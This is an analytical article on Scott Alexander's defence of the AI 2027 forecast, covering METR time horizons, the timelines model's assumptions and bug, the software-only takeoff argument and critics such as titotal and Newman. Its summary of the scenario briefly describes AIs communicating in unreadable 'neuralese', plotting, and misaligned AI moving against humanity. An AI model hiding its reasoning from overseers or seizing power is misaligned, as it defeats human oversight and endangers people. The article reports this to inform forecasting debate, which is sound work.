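# Astral Codex Ten's defence of AI 2027 against its critics

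## What does AI 2027 say, and how was its date worked out?

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The story follows AI month by month from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at every intellectual task. The five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), and he has defended the scenario's reasoning there and on the AI Futures Project's own blog. The date came from a simulation called the timelines model, and several of the later disputes are about how that simulation works.

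### The scenario and its authors

AI 2027, whose text Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of work with AI yields what a week and a half would yield without it. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it a month later. Automated research then produces AI that surpasses humans in mid-2027 and superintelligence around the end of the year. The story has two endings. In "Race", the AIs think and talk to each other in "neuralese", streams of internal numbers that researchers cannot read, and misaligned AI eventually moves against humanity. In "Slowdown", the companies accept weaker models that reason in readable English,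 catch the AI's plotting, and survive, though a few dozen executives and officials end up holding most of the power. AI 2027 warns that its authors are much less confident about what happens after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that held up unusually well. OpenAI later hired him. He left in 2024 after a public falling-out and founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was a Harvard student specialising in AI hardware.

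The numbers Alexander defends are mostly other people's work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he says he volunteered part-time from October 2024, helping with writing and publicity, and adds, "I can't take credit for the forecast itself". His co-authors credit him with rewriting their material in an engaging style. He also thought the scenario was somewhat fast.

### Where Alexander makes the case

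His posts on Astral Codex Ten, in order:

- April 2025: *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post.
- 8 April 2025: *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, his first long defence, which includes the argument that better software alone could take AI to superintelligence in about a year.
- Spring 2025: a notice on Astral Codex Ten that pointed readers to the AI Futures blog and invited them to question the team.
- 12 February 2026: *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post-mortem on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timelines model, whose central date now looks about twenty years too late, largely because of one bad parameter.
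- 15 May 2026: *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, against the reply that every exponential flattens out eventually.
- 11 June 2026: *My AI Opinions*, which gives his own odds and denies that he has changed his mind since AI 2027.
- July 2026: *Introducing Plan A*, on the group's follow-up scenario, in which he credits AI 2027 with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

On the AI Futures blog he wrote or co-wrote three posts, all within weeks of the launch:

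- *Beyond The Last Horizon*, on the trend behind the forecast.
- *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a round of replies to critics.
- *Why America Wins*, on the United States keeping its lead over China.

Alexander expected to move most of his AI blogging to the AI Futures Project's blog, but none of the posts it lists from December 2025 to October 2026 has his byline. They are mostly by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead, who published the rebuilt forecasting model with one other co-author in December 2025.

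### Time horizons

The forecast starts from measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR collected tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled humans on them, and recorded how often AI models succeeded at them. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. GPT-4 had an 80% horizon of about one minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of fifteen minutes.

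METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onward, the doubling time looked closer to three and a half months, but there were few data points, and METR said the difference was hard to tell from noise. It also suggested that growth might have sped up because companies had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could keep growth fast, or it could produce a one-time gain from easy improvements.

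METR used a horizon of one working month (167 hours) as its marker for economically transformative AI. Reaching it from fifteen minutes takes a little over nine doublings. AI would get there in the second half of 2030 if each doubling takes seven months, or in late 2027 if each takes three and a half. A few days after the AI Futures Project set out this comparison, OpenAI's newest models produced results that fit the faster curve, and Alexander reported them as support for the group's prediction. They do support it, but a few more points on a short trend cannot show how long the trend will last.

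By METR's formal definition, the human testers themselves had a horizon of only about an hour, so the graph has no natural "human level" for the AI line to cross, and the forecasters had to choose one. The AI Futures Project attributes the short human horizon to motivation, since few people will spend months on an artificial task for modest pay.

### The timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. Its definition is demanding: using 5% of its computing budget, a company could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. AI 2027 treats this milestone as the trigger for takeoff, the rapid progress from automated research to superintelligence.

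The inputs came from Lifland, from Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, and from a team at the forecasting company FutureSearch. For most quantities, they gave a range they were 80% sure contained the true value. Each run of the simulation draws one value from every range and works out a date, and thousands of runs produce a spread of dates. The forecast uses two methods.

The simpler one extends METR's trend line:

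1. Start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of fifteen minutes.
2. Pick the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central guess was about six working weeks, with a range from 16 to 4,000 hours. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought AI that could handle six-month projects in a real company would do, but doubted that METR's tidier tasks measured that ability, and raised the bar to compensate.
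3. Pick a current doubling time. Both used 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9.
4. Pick the shape of the trend. Lifland gave 45% to plain exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before) and 10% to growth that slows. Jurkovic's split was 50, 40 and 10.
5. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough to meet the definition.
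6. Subtract about one month, because companies have better models in-house than the ones they release.

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They set the threshold at 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores crossed that threshold sometime in 2026.

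An AI that aces RE-Bench still falls well short of replacing engineers, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close. These are their central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks (time horizon) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
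| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three about task length. Its date is later because of the other rows, especially feedback. Its forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score around ten times as often as human experts did, and real projects rarely offer that kind of feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that they had decent data only for time horizons and for cost and speed. The remaining rows are closer to educated guesses. Even so, the AI Futures Project says that this method shaped its views more than the trend extension did, and that it added the trend extension late, as a version readers could follow more easily.

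Both methods then add a feedback effect. As AI gets nearer to the milestone, it helps with more of the research, so a month's progress at the 2024 pace takes less than a calendar month. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, algorithmic progress is running at 8.5 times its unaided speed on Lifland's central estimate and 5.5 times on Jurkovic's. The simulation raises this multiplier gradually, but the original code had a bug in that step. In one example from Lifland and Jurkovic, the multiplier halfway to the milestone should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. They disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the median date by about nine months.

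### The arithmetic of superexponential growth

Step 4 of the trend method deserves a closer look, because one of its options has a peculiar mathematical property. Call the length of the first doubling T, and suppose each later doubling takes a fraction r less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T/r

The forecast assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time. If the first doubling takes seven months, which is METR's figure, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. Using the forecasters' own figure of 4.5 months shortens this to 45 months.

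Plain exponential growth never does this. In 70 months, at a steady seven months each, the horizon doubles ten times, which is growth of about a thousandfold. Starting from fifteen minutes, with working years of 2,000 hours, the two curves compare like this:

| Months elapsed | Exponential | Superexponential (r = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 56 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
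| 63 | 128 hours | about 470 working years |
| 70 | 256 hours | infinite |

For the first few years it would be hard to tell which curve one was on. Then they part company completely.

The forecast only requires AI's time horizon to cross a threshold before the curve reaches infinity. In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic doubt that infinite horizons would ever appear on METR's measure, since even a very capable AI will presumably fail somewhat more often as tasks get longer. But the shape of the curve still changes the date a lot. The figures here use the central guesses and leave out the adjustments for cost, secrecy and research speed-up. Jurkovic's threshold is about ten doublings away from fifteen minutes, and Lifland's is a little over sixteen. Counting from March 2025, steady 4.5-month doublings reach Jurkovic's threshold at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. If each doubling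 is 10% shorter than the last, those dates become August 2027 and spring 2028. The two forecasters' thresholds for how capable the AI must be differ eightyfold, but the superexponential curve reaches them less than eight months apart.

Critics strongly questioned whether there is reason to expect horizons to grow this way. The argument in favour is that long projects draw on general skills, such as planning and correcting one's own mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-month project has most of the skills it needs for a two-month one.

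### The dates that came out

The trend method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median in 2027; FutureSearch did not use it. The benchmarks and gaps method gave medians of October 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for FutureSearch, and these are the medians the AI Futures Project reported from its fuller analysis in spring 2025. The ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from December 2025 to beyond 2050, but 2027 was still among the most likely single years, which is where the title comes from. All three forecasters also gave later "all-things-considered" medians to allow for factors outside the models. These were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's post *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that this was done because a forecaster working inside a model finds it hard to consider everything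 that might cause delay.

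## Could automated research bring superintelligence within about a year?

The timelines model covers only the period up to the superhuman coder. AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving about a year after that, which is too soon for many new chip factories to be built, so the rapid progress has to come from software. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this a software-only singularity, in which AI improves through better algorithms while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed.

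### The argument, premise by premise

Sceptics of a fast takeoff, as Alexander describes them, point to two bottlenecks. AI progress needs computing power ("compute"), and automating the economy needs factories and permits. If both bind, AI gets slightly smarter, automates slightly more of the economy, chip-making included, and uses the new chips to get smarter again. That cycle would take decades. Alexander thinks AI can reach superintelligence before the second bottleneck matters, because the first is weaker than it looks:

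1. About half of the scaling of AI since 2020 came from algorithms that make better use of the same compute.
2. AI that can do research will speed up the algorithmic half.
3. Some of that speed-up needs no new hardware. The same researchers thinking faster would already help.
4. Each gain makes the AI a better researcher, so small gains compound.

He illustrates the first two premises with a calculation. It assumes that half of AI progress normally comes from hardware and half from algorithms. If hardware stops improving but algorithms improve ten times faster, overall progress runs at 0.5 × 10 = 5 times the old pace.

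The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If algorithms improve only twice as fast, the calculation becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and automated research only makes up for the missing hardware. Alexander's evidence is thin. The team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no extra compute, and "they mostly said somewhat faster". "Somewhat faster" could mean more or less than twice as fast. Surveys like this are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the answers gave little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

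The fourth premise also depends on AI improving faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise research won't accelerate, because easy discoveries come first and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Alexander says that working through this gives a takeoff of about a year, but the numbers behind that estimate are in the scenario's separate takeoff forecast.

### Fitting a century into a year

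Steve Newman laid out those numbers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The forecasters estimated how long humans would need for each stage with no AI help and no growth in compute, then how much AI would speed up research at each milestone. A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher.

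| Stage | Humans alone | Speed-up at the start | Time at that speed | Time if the speed-up climbs steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5× | 8 months | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× | 9 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× | 5 months | 2 months |

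The last two columns are simple division. Holding each speed-up at its starting value gives 22 months in total, while letting it climb smoothly to the next milestone's value (2,000× at superintelligence) gives about ten. So the one-year takeoff follows from the inputs, but the inputs are mostly guesses, as Newman points out. The 95 years, for instance, include a guess that the jump from AI research to every other intellectual task is about half as big as the stage before. The guesses come one after another, so an error in any of them carries through to the end.

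### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share *s* of the original work cannot go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most 1/*s*, however fast the rest becomes. A 250-fold speed-up is therefore impossible if more than 1/250 of the original work, or 0.4%, cannot go faster. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the limit is 0.05%.

Newman doubts that AI research is that uniform. It includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. Newman adds that in practice the law often starts to limit progress at speed-ups as small as twofold.

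How much would a stubborn remainder delay things? Take the 22-month version from the table and cap the speed-ups:

- If 1% of the work cannot speed up, the cap is 100× and the takeoff lasts about two and a half years.
- At 5%, the cap is 20× and it lasts more than six years.
- At 10%, the cap is 10× and it lasts about twelve.

A tiny snag costs months, but a moderate one turns the fast takeoff into something close to the sceptics' version.

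The takeoff forecast had tried to answer this objection in advance. It argued that research could more than double in speed if AI picked much better experiments, even if each experiment took as long to run as before. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, and that good choices cannot make up for every slow step.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different answer, which the AI Futures Project endorsed in its round-up of criticism. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher beats the best humans at the whole job, so it can speed up every task in it. Greenblatt's example was pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute. If the thousand best mathematicians were each copied a billion times and the copies ran at a thousand times human speed, mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times faster, despite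 the variety of tasks it involves.

Newman accepted the point in the comments, saying that the Amdahl objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But the definition that supports the speed-ups after the milestone also makes the milestone harder to reach. If "superhuman AI researcher" means an AI with no weak spots, humans with imperfect AI tools have to build the first one. Anyone who expects AI to stay uneven for a long time can therefore accept everything Greenblatt says and still expect a late takeoff.

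### The compute bottleneck

Greenblatt also conceded that "compute bottlenecks could be very important here!" AI research, unlike mathematics, depends on experiments that run on chips, so even a million brilliant researchers would have to wait for computing time if they shared one data centre.

Greenblatt asks how much more a better researcher could get out of a fixed supply of compute. The median employee at an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best one. A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, ahead of the best employee by twice the gap between median and best, so it would get 10 × 10, or a hundred, times as much out of each chip as the best employee does. Greenblatt calls this extrapolation "quite aggressive" but reasonable, since returns to talent show no sign of levelling off within the human range. Nobody has observed them outside that range,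 and I am less confident in this step than in the reply to Amdahl's law.

In a later model of Greenblatt's, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45 (Tadepalli 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). With compute fixed, making algorithms improve ten times faster, as in Alexander's calculation, takes about 66 times as much research labour. Just matching the old pace takes about 3.5 times as much. On this model, a fast takeoff with fixed compute needs far more labour but is still possible, and copying an AI researcher is an easy way to add labour. The model would mislead if some experiments have to be large, because no amount of extra labour could then replace the missing chips.

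### Who pays for the takeoff?

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued on economic grounds that progress slows as AI spreads, because nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, customers use up compute that could have gone to research, and the public pushes back. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects are real, but in its scenario most of the development happens out of public view, before AI spreads much further. Leicht had expected that answer and had already argued that investors and governments will keep increasing their commitments only if they see fast, successful deployment.

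The group replied that the takeoff lasts only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. Its example was Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion without having made a product.

So far the money has come from deploying models, as Leicht said it would have to. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. That revenue buys more compute. It also makes a year without new releases easier to finance, since a company could go on selling its older models while it kept the new ones for research.

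### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows

For a while the evidence favoured the sceptics. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Overall progress would have gained less, since those figures count only the engineers' work. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace.

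METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

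A doubling sounds modest next to 250-fold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies far more help for the researchers themselves:

1. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so algorithms had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
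3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Alexander's colleagues changed their forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) interpret METR's result as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

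Two objections to this reading matter for the software-only argument. The first, from Tadepalli, is that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If this is right, Anthropic's speed-up depended partly on added compute, whereas a software-only singularity assumes that compute stays fixed.

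The other objection, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have got the same boost as OpenAI, but later. Each company sped up once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had also found acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. METR allows that other causes probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the current speed. A second acceleration at Anthropic would be hard to explain as a delayed boost from reasoning models.

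The first premise, about the share of progress that comes from algorithms, has held up better than the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the algorithmic share is 70%, for example, Alexander's calculation gives a sevenfold pace instead of fivefold, and algorithmic progress needs to be only 1.4 times as fast to make up for frozen hardware.

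But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is the sceptics' point. Companies found these algorithms while they had a growing supply of chips for experiments. Some algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so the gains from them would run out if training runs stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is probably small, given how companies seem to measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

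The situation in late 2026 therefore looks much more like the early part of Alexander's argument than it did a year before. AI is speeding up AI research by a meaningful amount, but no company has yet shown that the speed-up would continue with a fixed number of chips.

### Alexander's other takeaways

Alexander expected people to be frightened by AI-assisted hacking before AI-assisted bioterrorism, because AI was improving fastest at coding, hacking needs no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, which fits his prediction well. Alexander also expected heavy pressure for governments to step in, but Anthropic imposed this restriction itself.

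In the scenario, open models, which anyone can download, trail the leaders by a year or two. A takeoff of the same length would end before they caught up, so they could not act as a check on superintelligence. Even a shorter lag would matter, because at five times the normal pace, six months would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress. However, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that if frontier models need as little compute as Kaplan's figures suggest, groups with modest, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous ones. Those groups would still need the leaders' algorithms.

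If the takeoff is this fast, campaigns and laws will come too late, and safety will depend on a few insiders: a company's leaders, its alignment team and any ordinary employees who object. Alexander therefore opposed urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, though he told readers to check with experts before acting on his view. He thought that if a company published its safety cases, the number of people examining its plans could rise from tens to hundreds.

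Outsiders now see more than he feared, but months late. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That delay of almost four months would be nearly a third of a one-year takeoff. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own risk teams', which would shorten the delay if the company follows through.

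The scenario has superintelligence transform industry within about a year. Its precedent is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, the plant was producing a bomber every hour. Superintelligent planners with unlimited money and political support might do better, especially in special economic zones free of normal regulations. Alexander wrote that he was sceptical but had only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' research. Nobody can test the claim until superintelligence exists. The software-only argument does not depend on this claim, because it has superintelligence arriving before the rest of the economy has changed much.

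## Does assuming ever-faster progress undermine the timelines model?

A takeoff in 2027 requires a superhuman coder by then. The timelines model forecasts one that early partly because it assigns a 40 to 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Critics challenged that assumption almost immediately.

In April 2025 Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, objected that the curve's forecast barely depends on how capable AI is today. He said even "a sloth with an abacus" would become AGI (AI that matches humans across the board) within a few years. Johnson changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings to the progress needed. At a steady 4.5 months each,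 those would add more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, all future doublings fit into 45 months, however many there are.

The AI Futures Project replied in the round-up of criticism that Alexander wrote or co-wrote. It admitted that its implementation was "quick-and-dirty" and does not work for arbitrary starting points. It also said that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because neither the recent data nor the argument about planning skills would hold at that level.

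Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a better answer in late 2025. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a much weaker AI must start with much longer ones. Under that rule, the 15-nanosecond AI would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach infinity. This answers the objection about the sloth, and it also commits the forecasters to the claim that earlier doublings were slower by a definite amount.

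### titotal's critique and the replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June, is the most detailed attack on the timelines model. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked through the model's roughly 300 lines of code. Alexander's colleagues responded rather than Alexander himself. Lifland commented the same day, also on behalf of Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They published a much longer reply in late 2025.

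titotal sharpened Johnson's point: start at a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and the curve still delivers a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The model also treated both the 15-minute start and the 10% reduction as exactly known, although the 10% is one of the most influential numbers in it. Lifland's next version gave the 10% a range. The forecasters doubted that a range for the starting horizon would change much.

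titotal then ran the model backwards and found that the past it gave wasn't believable. With Jurkovic's numbers, the model put AI progress in 2025 at 66% faster than in 2022, purely because of AI's help with research. Jurkovic's own estimate of that speed-up was 3 to 30%.

In June Lifland had not studied this part closely and thought the speed-ups looked reasonable. titotal turned out to be right, because of the coding bug that the forecasters disclosed in December. Let *x* be the share of the way to the superhuman coder. With Lifland's estimates, the multiplier on algorithmic progress was:

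- in the code: 1.1^(1−x) × 8.5^x
- as Lifland intended: 1 + 0.1^(1−x) × 7.5^x

Before 2025, *x* is negative. Going back in time, the first formula falls towards zero, which would mean AI once slowed research, while the second approaches 1, which would mean AI gave no help.

Fixing the bug, along with the other corrections that Johnson and titotal prompted and a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in the trend method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo call revisions like this normal in a young field, and 30% is still a serious possibility. But in June they had said that the critique would not move their median significantly, a sentence that Lifland later edited.

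The same bug had spoiled the fit to older AI models' time horizons. Fixing it makes the superexponential curve fit them much better and the plain exponential curve fit worse. The forecasters admit this was luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

A rough check that leaves out research speed-ups shows that past data do little to settle whether progress is accelerating. GPT-4, with a one-minute horizon, came out 23 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-3, with a two-second horizon, came out 57 months before it. The superexponential curve gives gaps of 23 and 69 months. Steady 4.5-month doublings fit worse, giving 18 and 40 months. Steady doublings of a little over six months give about 25 and 56, a better fit overall than either.

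The forecasters completely withdrew one argument. They had counted the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as a sign of superexponential growth, but titotal pointed out that shrinking delays bunch releases together and make progress look faster than it is. The forecasters also accepted that their "exponential" case is superexponential once AI speeds up research, and changed the wording.

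**Rival curves.** titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and could hardly tell them apart by eye. One reached infinity by 2030. The other, "quadexp", reached a horizon of a few months by then. titotal went on to draw six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would cross the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder:

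| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (six weeks) | Lifland's threshold (ten years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

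The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their blog, though Lifland thought quadexp less plausible than the group's own curve. They were right to agree, because with so few data points, the data can only rule out the wilder curves. Choosing among the rest requires an argument about how AI learns.

The forecasters preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, but titotal thought even less of it. It starts from an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, and the fit depends on the curve's ceiling. When the ceiling was estimated from the data, the curve put AI near the maximum already. The forecasters instead set the ceiling at 2.0 and reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. All of those values are above the 1.5 that AI had to reach, whereas with a ceiling of 1.4 it would never reach that score.

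The simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the fitted curve. Those ranges were August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, while the curve implied a date between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal at first claimed that the write-up left out these ranges, then found them in a table and apologised.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the ceiling, arguing that it made no sense for the curve to flatten at about half of the 1.0 that reference solutions already scored. They also defended adjusting a fit by judgement, but agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear. They largely conceded that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose. It was left over from before METR published its time horizons, and the next model did not include it.

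AI 2027's website showed a graph with a smooth curve running through METR's data to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander shared a version on Astral Codex Ten as "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo posted one too, but the timelines model had not produced the curve. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look better. Alexander corrected one version, which had labelled 50% horizons as 80% horizons, after titotal pointed out the error.

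Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph, and later found that its curve also had a bug. They added that the curve ran higher in 2025 than a typical path from the model, so comparing new AI systems with it had understated the evidence for short timelines. That is a fair point about speed. But as they also acknowledged, the results Alexander had welcomed were mostly evidence about how fast horizons double, and gave little evidence about whether the doublings were getting shorter.

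### Do long tasks get easier to add?

The data don't show which curve is right, so the case for ever-faster progress depends heavily on the argument in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* that long projects draw mainly on general skills. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by programming, raising money and hiring as each became necessary, and by regrouping when something failed. He didn't have to learn a separate skill for twenty-year projects. An AI should therefore need fewer new skills to get from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks than from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, though both are increases of about 100,000-fold.

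titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because short tasks come with far more examples and tutorials to learn from. *Beyond The Last Horizon* itself supplies a reason to worry. Companies train AI mostly on short tasks because those are cheap to run and easy to grade, and nobody can have an AI practise founding a company a billion times a day. So shared skills make long tasks easier to add and scarce training makes them harder. The argument gives no way of telling which effect is larger, and nothing in it picks out 10%.

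It is also unclear when the effect should begin. In his June 2025 revision, Lifland put the probability that growth would become superexponential at some stage, often after a delay, at about 90%. titotal found the delay arbitrary. Lifland answered that the case for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons than at short ones, and later guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons between weeks and months. If so, it could not have shown up at the horizons of minutes and hours available in 2025.

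By late 2025 the forecasters were relying on a second argument, which they had treated warily in April. A superintelligence would beat humans at coding tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. If such an AI is coming, growth must speed up at some point. They now thought that their original 45% had been too low. But the argument assumes that superintelligence is coming, and a sceptic can accept the logic and conclude that the present trend does not lead there. The speed-up could also come after the superhuman coder, too late to affect the date in dispute.

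The successor model, published in December 2025, still depends heavily on this choice. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, and there is little data to estimate it. In January 2026 a main contributor to METR's original time-horizon study warned that changing this parameter alone can move the first automated coder, the model's milestone for full automation of coding, anywhere between 2028 and 2050. When one reader removed the assumption of superexponential growth, the date moved to 2042.

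### What horizons have done since 2025

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore returned to the slow pace of one doubling every seven months. But by January 2026 METR's author estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original study, or one doubling every three and a half months.

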